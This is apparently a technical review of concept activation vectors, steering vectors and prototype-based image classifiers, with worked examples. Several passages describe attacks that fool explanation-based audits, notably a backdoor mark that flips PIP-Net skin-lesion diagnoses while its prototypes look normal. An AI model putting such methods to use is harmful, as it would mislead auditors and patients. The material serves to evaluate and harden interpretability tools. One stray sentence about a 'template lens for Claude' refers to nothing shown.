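Suppose we split the network at one layer, so that $f$ turns a picture $x$ into an activation and $h$ turns that activation into the logit for "zebra". The researcher runs pictures of striped things and random pictures through $f$, then trains a linear classifier to tell the two groups of activations apart. The concept activation vector $v$ is the unit vector perpendicular to the classifier's flat boundary, pointing toward the striped side. "Striped" needn't be one of the network's own categories, and Kim and colleagues sometimes needed only 30 pictures of a concept.

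For each zebra picture, the sensitivity to stripes is the directional derivative

$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h(f(x) + \epsilon v) - h(f(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h(f(x)) \cdot v,$$

which is the rate at which the zebra logit rises as the activation moves toward "striped". The concept's score is the share of zebra pictures for which $S(x)$ is positive. Here are five pictures, with $v = (0.8, 0.6)$:

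| Picture | Gradient $\nabla h$ | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.20 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 0.80 |
| 3 | (−0.3, 0.5) | 0.06 |
| 4 | (−0.1, 0.2) | 0.04 |
| 5 | (0.1, −0.8) | −0.40 |

Four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the score is 0.8. A score near 1 means stripes favor "zebra", a score near 0 means they count against it, and a score near 0.5 means they have no consistent effect. Picture 3 affects the score as much as picture 1, although its sensitivity is more than 30 times smaller.

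Meaningless vectors can also get extreme scores. If only a matrix multiplication separates the layer from the output, the gradient is the same for every picture. Every vector then scores exactly 0 or 1, even one trained to separate two sets of random pictures. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the vector many times, typically 500, with different random pictures, and use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, this test rejected a high score for "dotted" on zebras. But every run uses the same concept pictures, so the test can't detect flaws in them, such as striped pictures that mostly show animals.

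### Networks with a known answer

To test the score, Kim and colleagues made pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written on each. They trained four networks, each with a different share of the captions replaced by random words. They then measured each network's accuracy on pictures without captions to see what it had learned to rely on. All four recognized cabs mainly from the picture, and the concept scores matched this result. For cucumbers, the networks differed, and those with higher accuracy on uncaptioned pictures also had higher scores for the picture. This is good evidence that the score can work, though a picture and its caption are much easier to tell apart than most concepts.

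The same paper reports a study in which 50 people judged whether the picture or the caption had more effect on a network's output. They looked at saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the output. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The study is evidence against saliency maps, but it doesn't show that people would do better with concept vectors, because nobody in it saw a concept score.

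In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested concepts on people, using weighted lists of concepts instead of these scores. Participants predicted a network's output correctly 64.8% of the time with eight concepts and 60.0% with example pictures. The standard deviations were 24 and 30 percentage points, so the difference is small by comparison. When the number of concepts rose from 8 to 32, the share of concepts that people recognized in each picture fell from 72% to 57%.

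### Disagreement between layers

A concept has a separate vector at each layer. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, asked whether a step $v_1$ at one layer could always have the same effect as a fixed step $v_2$ at a later one. If $g$ is the computation between the layers, this requires

$$g(a + v_1) = g(a) + v_2 \quad \text{for every activation } a.$$

Common network units break this rule. For example, a unit that replaces negative numbers with zero outputs 2 for an input of 2 and 0 for an input of −3. Adding 1 to each input raises the first output by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, so no fixed later step matches both changes. Nicolson and colleagues prove that an exact match is possible only if $g$ is linear apart from a part that repeats with period $v_1$, a condition that a real network is very unlikely to meet.

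A concept's score can differ between layers of the same model. In ResNet-50, a common image classifier, linear classifiers detected "striped" with over 96% accuracy at every layer tested. The score at a late layer suggested that stripes count toward "tiger" and "leopard", but earlier layers showed no such sensitivity. To measure agreement across layers, Nicolson and colleagues take the share $q$ of layers whose score is above that of random vectors and compute $|2q - 1|$, which is 0.5 if three of four layers agree. The average for ResNet-50 was 0.87, but 14% of the combinations of class and concept scored 0.5 or less. Most conclusions would therefore hold at a different layer, but a researcher who tests only one layer can't tell which ones.

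Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing vectors at several layers. *GCAV* (2025) proposes a single global vector instead, which is easier to report but could hide a real difference between layers.

### Mixed concepts and fixed positions

A vector labelled "red" may also encode something else. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks to recognize striped triangles in artificial pictures of colored shapes. When every combination of color and shape was equally common, only "striped" and "triangle" scored high in several layers. When triangles were the only red shapes, "red" scored high too.

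A small overlap is enough to cause this. Suppose the second coordinate represents "triangle", and the network's output depends only on that coordinate, with a gradient of (0, 1) for every picture. If the vector for "red" is (0.99, 0.14), the sensitivity is always 0.14, and "red" gets a perfect score of 1.

Nicolson and colleagues consider the high score for "red" misleading, because the network classified every striped triangle correctly. I don't think this accuracy is enough to show that, because red was evidence for a triangle in the training pictures, and the network could have given it some weight without making mistakes. Testing the network on red squares would help show whether it did. The paper instead compares the concept vectors with each other, since a high cosine similarity between "red" and "triangle" is a sign that their scores can't be separated.

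A concept vector can also encode where the concept appears in the picture. Convolutional networks arrange their activations in a grid that roughly matches regions of the picture, so the vector has a set of entries for each cell. If the example pictures all have stripes on the left, most of the vector's length will be in the left cells. Plotting the length in each cell shows this. Researchers can also use such vectors deliberately. For the class "striped triangles on the left", vectors for stripes on the left scored high, while vectors for stripes on the right often scored no differently from random vectors.

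Nicolson and colleagues applied these checks to a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. Classifiers for medical concepts such as irregular streaks were only 50–65% accurate when the comparison set was random pictures, and 60–75% accurate when it was pictures that doctors had labelled as lacking the feature. The scores were mostly consistent across layers, and irregular features counted toward a melanoma diagnosis, as a doctor would expect. But with the doctor-labelled comparison set, the vectors for regular and irregular versions of a feature were often more similar to each other than to any other vector, probably because they shared the same comparison pictures. The researchers concluded that neither set of scores was meaningful, although many would have looked convincing in a paper.

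### Why the classifier's direction can be wrong

The direction that best detects a concept may differ from the direction in which the concept moves the activations. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, trace this to distractors, which are variations in the activations that have nothing to do with the concept. If $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average activations with and without the concept, and both groups have covariance $\Sigma$, a standard linear classifier has a normal proportional to

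$$\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-).$$

The template lens for Claude has the same form. Suppose the concept adds (1, 0) to the activation and

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The normal then points along (2, −1), because subtracting some of the second entry helps the classifier cancel noise in the first, even though the concept doesn't change the second entry. If the network's output rises with the second entry and doesn't depend on the first, the concept has no effect on the output. But the sensitivity along the normal is −0.45 for every picture, so the score is 0, which suggests that the concept counts strongly against the class.

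Pahde and colleagues recommend the difference of means, $\mu_+ - \mu_-$, which they call a pattern-based vector. To compare it with the linear classifier's normal, they added artifacts such as timestamps to medical pictures and recorded how each picture's activation changed. In VGG16, an older image classifier, the difference of means was closer to the true change at every layer, but the normal was better at detecting the artifact.

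They also used the vectors to train networks not to rely on the timestamp. In VGG16, training with the difference of means reduced the share of relevance that an attribution method assigned to the timestamp from 62% to 26%, while training with classifier normals reduced it to 54–60%. In two other networks, neither kind of vector changed this share much. The difference of means removes only distractors that vary independently of the concept, so if most of the camel pictures contain sand, the vector for "camel" will also represent sand.

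### Different pictures, different vectors

Ramaswamy and colleagues computed vectors for 32 concepts in one network twice, once with pictures from each of two public datasets. The vectors detected their concepts well in both datasets, but the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1. Some of this mismatch may come from differences in the distractors rather than in the concepts, so it would be useful to repeat the comparison with differences of means. Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing example pictures that resemble the network's training data.

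The choice of pictures without the concept also matters, and in *Concept Activation Vectors*, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) demonstrate an attack that exploits it. *GCAV* describes a related attack on the concept pictures. Altering pictures of dots so that their activations resembled those of stripes raised the "dotted" score for zebras from 0.52 to 0.96, without any change to the network. Anyone who relies on such a score in an audit should therefore ask to see the pictures used to compute it.

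Even with genuine examples, the score can vary from run to run. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, prove that a vector's variance falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random pictures. The variance of the score often levels off instead, because sensitivities close to zero keep changing sign. Suppose new random pictures change our "striped" vector to (0.96, 0.28), about 21 degrees from the original. The five sensitivities become 2.20, 0.96, −0.15, −0.04 and −0.13, and the score falls from 0.8 to 0.4.

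Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the random pictures among several runs and averaging the scores. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, would rather use all the pictures for one vector and replace each yes-or-no vote with

$$\Phi\big(S(x)/\tau(x)\big),$$

where $\tau(x)$ is the standard deviation of the sensitivity due to error in the vector, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If the vector's error has a standard deviation of 0.25 in every direction, the scores in our example become 0.69 and 0.53. Under a Gaussian model, a version of this method matches the average over several runs with no more variance, which makes it the better use of the same pictures. But each vote estimates only how likely it is that the sensitivity is positive. With enough pictures, the slightly mixed vector for "red" would still score close to 1.

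### Encoded but unused

Suppose one entry of an activation encodes shape and another encodes color, but later layers use only the shape entry. A probe, meaning a separate classifier trained on the activations, can still decode the color perfectly because training didn't force the network to discard it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested language-processing networks on tasks that did or did not require a grammatical property such as tense. Probes recovered the property about equally well in both cases.

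*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers that count objects. In the final layer, the number could be decoded from the activations at the objects' patches, but those activations had no causal influence on the answer. In the middle layers, the activations at those patches did influence the answer, although the number was only weakly decodable from them.

The derivative test improves on a probe's accuracy because it involves the rest of the network. In the example with shape and color, the gradient along color is zero, which correctly indicates that the network doesn't use color. But the derivative describes only the effect of a tiny change. Suppose the zebra logit is the larger of a signal for stripes, at 3, and a signal for the mane, at 2. The gradient for the mane is zero, yet the network would rely on the mane if the stripes were hidden. A positive derivative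 means that more stripes would help, which can be true of a picture with no visible stripes. Removing the stripes from the picture, or their direction from the activation, tests more directly whether they contributed.

Such interventions also show that a probe's direction is a poor indicator of what the network uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke down a language model's true-or-false probe into sparse autoencoder features. Ablating features chosen partly by how active they were flipped the model's behavior 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as ablating the features most aligned with the probe.

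### Concept vectors in language models

Researchers now use concept vectors at least as much to steer language models as to explain image classifiers. For example, the concept vectors that Anthropic's researchers split into two parts in Claude were differences of means. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods for detecting concepts and for steering on two Gemma 2 models. Difference of means was among the best at detection, but asking for the concept in the prompt was the best way to steer, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoders did poorly at both tasks. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the result for sparse autoencoders and argues that they can outperform simple baselines.

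The choice of examples also matters for steering vectors. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes earlier findings that steering success varies with the concept, prompt template and layer, and often depends more on the dataset than on the model. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* offers a check that takes little computation. A steering vector is the average difference in activations between paired examples with and without the concept. It tends to be more reliable when the individual differences point in nearly the same direction as their average. For example, differences of (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with their average, which suggests that the examples don't share one clear direction.

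### Reusing labels in another model

Collecting examples for every concept in every new model is slow. Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Atlas-Alignment*, label one model's features and transfer the labels to others. Their "atlas" is a set of about 16,000 or 65,000 sparse autoencoder features from Gemma 2 2B, with descriptions written by an automated system. They run the same 500,000 texts through Gemma and the new model, and record each feature's highest activation in each text. With one row per text, this gives two matrices, $A_{\text{atlas}}$ and $A_{\text{new}}$. They then find the matrix $T$ that solves

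$$\min_T \lVert A_{\text{new}} - A_{\text{atlas}} T^\top \rVert_F^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad TT^\top = I.$$

The constraint allows only a rotation or reflection, apart from the difference in dimensions. To find "chess" in the new model, a researcher makes a list with 1 for each atlas feature whose label concerns chess and 0 for the rest, then multiplies it by $T$. The researcher can use the result to score the new model's features by how well they match "chess", and also as a steering vector.

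The mapping works well by several measures. Puri and colleagues generated texts about each of 454 features of a Llama model, passed them through the atlas and checked where the right feature ranked in the result. The average of 1 divided by the rank was 0.97, compared with 0.015 for random guessing and 0.03 for a mapping found by ordinary linear regression. The features' descriptions had passed a reliability filter, so typical features may be harder to find. A broader test ranked texts by how strongly they expressed an atlas feature. Average precision was 0.36–0.49 across the models, well above the 0.046 expected by chance but far below the maximum of 1.

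Steering vectors were scored by how far they raised the share of on-topic replies from its usual level toward 100%. Steering five Llama layers at once closed 85% of that gap, compared with about 2% for random directions. When asked for a joke while steered toward sleep, Llama explained that a pillow went to bed early "because it was down". The score doesn't reflect whether the text still makes sense.

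The ranking and retrieval tests compare activations without using the atlas's labels, so they show that the mapping is good but not that the labels are right. If a feature labelled "chess" really responds to any numbered list of moves, the matching feature in every model mapped to the atlas gets the same wrong label. Finding the same "deception" feature in ten models wouldn't independently confirm the label, because all ten would take it from the atlas. Wrong labels are a real risk, since Heap and colleagues found that automated descriptions often scored about as well for randomised networks as for trained ones. If the new model has a concept that Gemma lacks, the atlas would also have no label for it, and the mapping could describe it only through other concepts. Before relying on a transferred label, a researcher should read the texts that most strongly activate the matched feature in the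 new model.

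## Prototype networks: explaining a prediction by a similar example

A concept vector depends on someone choosing and labelling examples of the concept. ProtoPNet, the network Chen, Li and colleagues introduced in *This Looks Like That* (2018), uses examples without such labels. It identifies a bird's species by comparing parts of a photograph with stored parts of training photographs. The explanation consists of the matching pairs, such as the new bird's head beside the head of a known clay-colored sparrow.

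### How ProtoPNet reaches a decision

The first part of ProtoPNet is an ordinary convolutional network, which turns a photograph into a 7-by-7 grid with one vector per cell. The next layer holds the prototypes, which are vectors of the same length. There are ten per species, or 2,000 for the 200 species in CUB-200-2011, a standard collection of bird photographs. For each prototype, this layer computes the squared distance $d^2$ to all 49 vectors in the grid and keeps the highest similarity:

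$$s = \max_{\text{cells}}\; \log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon}.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the score finite. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, a perfect match scores 9.21, a squared distance of 0.1 scores about 2.40, and a squared distance of 1 scores about 0.69.

The last layer scores each species by adding up the weighted similarities. At first, each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other species. Suppose there are only two species with one prototype each, and the closest cells to the two prototypes are at squared distances of 0.1 and 1.

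| Species | Similarity | Score with the starting weights | Score without negative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clay-colored sparrow | 2.40 | 2.40 − 0.5 × 0.69 = 2.05 | 2.40 |
| Brewer's sparrow | 0.69 | 0.69 − 0.5 × 2.40 = −0.51 | 0.69 |
| Probability of clay-colored sparrow | | 93% | 85% |

In the first of three training stages, gradient descent adjusts the convolutional network and the prototypes while the last layer stays fixed. The objective rewards correct answers, pulls at least one cell of each photograph toward a prototype of the right species, and pushes every cell away from the prototypes of other species.

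The resulting prototypes need not correspond to any real picture. The second stage therefore moves each prototype $p_j$ to the nearest vector from a training photograph of the same species:

$$p_j \leftarrow \arg\min_{z}\, \lVert z - p_j \rVert.$$

Each prototype is now the activation of a real patch that people can look at. Chen and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions, moving the prototypes slightly doesn't change predictions that the network made correctly and confidently. The third stage retrains the last layer and penalizes negative weights, so that fewer explanations take the form "it isn't a Brewer's sparrow".

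ProtoPNet was about as accurate as ordinary networks. With cropped photographs, it was more accurate than the ordinary versions of two base networks, by 1.5 and 2.9 percentage points, and less accurate than the ordinary versions of four others, by 0.3 to 3.5 points. Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the best networks of the time, but a complete explanation then involves about 6,000 prototypes.

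### What the design guarantees

The strongest point in ProtoPNet's favor is Chen and colleagues' argument that its explanations are "actually used during classification and are not created posthoc". A concept vector may point in a direction that the network doesn't use, but ProtoPNet computes its prediction as a weighted sum of similarity scores. If the similarity to the clay-colored sparrow fell from 2.40 to 0.69, that species' score would fall by about 1.7 points.

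However, this guarantee applies only to the scores, not the pictures. A person sees two patches and has to guess what they have in common, while the score depends on vectors from a convolutional network that is as hard to interpret as any other.

Even the scores can be an incomplete explanation if people see only the strongest matches. With the starting weights, the clay-colored sparrow's lead in the example is 1.5 times the difference between the two similarities, so a similarity of 2.40 doesn't guarantee the prediction unless the other similarity is known to be lower. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) introduces a method for finding explanations that guarantee the prediction, and *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) extends it to other measures of similarity. These guarantees also concern the network's vectors, so they can't ensure that a match makes sense to a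 person.

### Invisible noise and image compression

For a matching pair to explain a prediction, patches that the network scores as similar should look similar to people, and vice versa. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) tested both directions.

In the first experiment, the researchers changed pixels by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, too little for people to notice. They designed these changes to weaken a prototype's match in one part of a photograph and strengthen it in another. In one case, a prototype showing a bird's head came to match the stomach of the bird in the photograph, and the network still named the right species. They tried this on 200 photographs for each of two networks and counted a success if they could move any of the five strongest matches. They succeeded on 99.5% of the photographs for one network and 93.0% for the other.

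This kind of noise also fools ordinary networks, and it is unlikely to arise by accident. The second experiment is more worrying because it tests a problem that could occur in practice. Hoffmann and colleagues saved the photographs of 100 randomly chosen species as low-quality JPEG files and left the photographs of the other 100 unchanged. Three networks trained on this mixture were 80–82% accurate on test photographs compressed in the same way, but only 45–50% accurate on the originals. They had evidently learned to use traces of compression, which narrow the choice to half the species, yet their explanations still showed ordinary parts of birds.

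For example, suppose the first entry of each vector represents the pattern on the bird's head and the second represents compression.

| Patch | Vector | Squared distance | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | (1, 1) | | |
| Test photograph, compressed | (0.9, 0.7) | 0.10 | 2.40 |
| Same photograph, original | (0.9, 0) | 1.01 | 0.69 |

A person would see the same kind of head in all three patches. In the two-species example, removing the compression would eliminate the clay-colored sparrow's lead, and nobody could tell why by looking at the pictures. Pictures from two hospitals could differ in a similar way if they came from different scanners.

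Hoffmann and colleagues also tried countermeasures. Training on pictures with adversarial noise reduced the success rate of the first attack to 34% and 27%, but also lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Compressing a random half of the training pictures, regardless of species, reduced the accuracy gap between compressed and original photographs to within two points. This works well, but only if the developers already suspect that compression matters.

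### Evidence outside the highlighted box

ProtoPNet marks each match with a box around the region of highest similarity. But the vector in a cell depends on a wider area than the box, because every convolution mixes in information from neighboring cells. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured the effect by changing only the pixels outside the box, choosing the changes that most reduced the strongest prototype's similarity. The similarity fell by 23.7% on average, and accuracy fell from 76.4% to 68.2%.

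These figures show the effect of deliberately manipulating the surroundings, which probably matter less in an ordinary photograph. Sacha and colleagues also found a fairly effective fix. They ran each training picture through the network a second time with everything outside the matched region masked, and penalized any difference between the two similarity maps. They also covered random rectangles in the training pictures. With these changes, the attack reduced similarity by only 1.7% and accuracy from 76.5% to 74.0%.

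The accuracy of a successor called TesNet fell from 81.6% to 75.8%, even though its strongest similarity fell by just 3.4%, which made the repair seem hardly necessary. Changes elsewhere in the picture can evidently alter the prediction while leaving the strongest match almost unchanged.

### Whether people see the likeness

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) recruited 950 people for 19 studies of four explanation methods. For ProtoPNet, people's ratings of how similar the patches looked had no significant relationship with the network's scores. But the reported p-values correspond to only about ten data points, so the test could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

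The participants' decisions are more informative. They believed 73.2% of ProtoPNet's correct predictions after seeing the explanation, but also 53.6% of its wrong ones. When they saw explanations for four candidate species, they picked the correct one 54.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The explanations help somewhat, but they also make many wrong predictions convincing.

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) thought detailed ratings were unreliable, so they asked simpler questions in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*. They tested six prototype networks on images of birds, of cars, and of cats, dogs and their wild relatives, and outlined the matched regions more precisely than a box does.

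| What people judged or did | ProtoPNet | Best prototype network |
|---|---|---|
| The prototype marks a relevant part | 65.5% | 95.2% (TesNet) |
| The prototype and the matched region show similar things | 40.4% | 43.0% (TesNet) |
| Correctly predicted the network's decision from its matches | 96.0% | 96.0% (ProtoPNet) |

People usually didn't see the likeness behind the matches, despite the high figure in the last row. Each match came with a number for its species and a measure of its strength, so participants could add up the votes. The test also left out photographs for which the ten strongest prototypes didn't reproduce the network's decision. TesNet's results show that a network can have clear prototypes and still match them to the wrong things.

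Prototypes score lower on stricter questions. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022), 15 users found only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes fully useful for identifying the class.

### Classifying birds with pieces of cars

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, tested whether a prototype network needs meaningful prototypes. They trained ProtoViT, a prototype network based on a vision transformer, to recognize birds. They then replaced every prototype with the most similar vector they could find in photographs of cars, and fine-tuned the network. Accuracy fell only from 87.2% to 85.7% in the most accurate of three versions, but from 84.5% to 77.8% in the smallest. In one explanation, the network matched the eye of a least auklet, a small seabird, to a car's headlight with a similarity of 3.23 out of 4.

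Prototypes can work like landmarks on a map. Distances to enough landmarks fix a position, whichever landmarks one uses. In the same way, 2,000 similarities to car parts can show where a bird's vector lies in the network's space, and the last layer can learn which positions belong to which species. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that prototypes are meaningful, though normal ones may still be, since ordinary training uses patches of the right species.

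Baniecki and Biecek also attacked PIP-Net, another prototype network, in versions trained to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones. They retrained it so that a small mark in a corner of the picture would flip the diagnosis while the matched prototypes stayed nearly the same. In the most vulnerable version, the mark flipped 91% of diagnoses, while accuracy on unmarked pictures went from 87.6% to 87.5%. An auditor looking through all the prototypes wouldn't find the mark, because it doesn't appear in the pictures used to display them.

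PIP-Net's design should let it abstain when a picture is unlike its training data. Baniecki and Biecek couldn't reproduce this. Their medical networks treated about 65% of bird photographs as familiar.

### Describing, retraining and removing prototypes

Two red patches might match because of their color, shape or texture, and the pictures don't show which. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) changes such properties in a picture and measures the effect on the similarity. A short text beside the prototype can then state, for example, that hue matters more than shape. The method tests only the properties someone chose to vary, so it wouldn't reveal a dependence on compression unless compression was one of them. A more recent network, LucidPPN, handles color separately from other visual features.

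PIP-Net instead tries to bring the network's similarity closer to human perception. During training, it receives two altered versions of the same picture. For each patch, it computes how strongly the patch belongs to each prototype, as proportions $z'$ and $z''$ that add up to 1, and adds the penalty

$$-\log(z' \cdot z'').$$

With two prototypes, proportions of (0.9, 0.1) in both versions give a penalty of 0.20. If the second version changes to (0.1, 0.9), the penalty rises to 1.71. The penalty teaches the network to ignore the alterations used in training. It doesn't directly teach the network that the heads of two different birds look alike, because both versions come from the same photograph.

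*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) found PIP-Net more accurate than ProtoPNet in two comparisons, but a single prediction involved about 70 of its prototypes, which is a lot to check. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) proposes using user feedback to split PIP-Net prototypes that mix several concepts.

ProtoPool changes the similarity score itself. A prototype scores higher when it matches one place in the picture much better than the rest, which should favor distinctive parts over background. The results conflict on whether this helps. *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (2021) reports that it made the prototypes substantially easier for users to interpret, but people in Davoodi and colleagues' study accepted only 31.7% of ProtoPool's matches, a smaller share than for ProtoPNet. That comparison may be unfair to ProtoPool,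 which reached only about 50% accuracy on cars when Davoodi and colleagues trained it.

Removing bad prototypes is simpler. ProtoPNet's developers already pruned prototypes whose closest patches came from many species, since these usually showed background. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) lets users delete prototypes and get a working network without slow retraining. For a user study, the researchers added misleading patches to the training photographs, and 27 of the network's 1,509 prototypes clearly focused on them. These prototypes were easy to recognize, but one that responds to compression would look like a normal piece of a bird, so users would have no reason to delete it.

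Background prototypes can also go unnoticed if developers check only accuracy. *Diverse by Design* (2026) describes a ProtoPNet that detects forged videos of faces. Two of its prototypes showed cheeks and eight showed background. A redesigned network had prototypes for the eyes, nose, mouth and other parts of the face, but its accuracy was almost the same (93.2–93.8%, compared with 93.2% for the original).

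Automatic tests of prototypes need pictures in which people have labelled the parts. One such test, consistency, measures whether a prototype matches the same body part in different pictures. *OPAL* (2026) could run this test on only one of five collections, the bird photographs. LucidPPN scored highest there, but *OPAL* points out that LucidPPN's training used automatically generated outlines of body parts, which may have helped. Even a prototype that matches the head every time could be responding to something about the head that people don't notice.

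*DisParQ* (2026) instead used 120 human participants, who judged prototypes from PIP-Net and two newer methods without knowing which method had produced them. Some questions asked whether a prototype consistently marked the same part. The paper's own method, also called DisParQ, did significantly better than one of the other two on cars. On PartImageNet, a more varied collection, participants gave all three methods similarly low ratings. Developers have tested most prototype networks on birds and cars, where every picture shows the same few parts, so those results may be a poor guide to how well prototypes work on more varied pictures.
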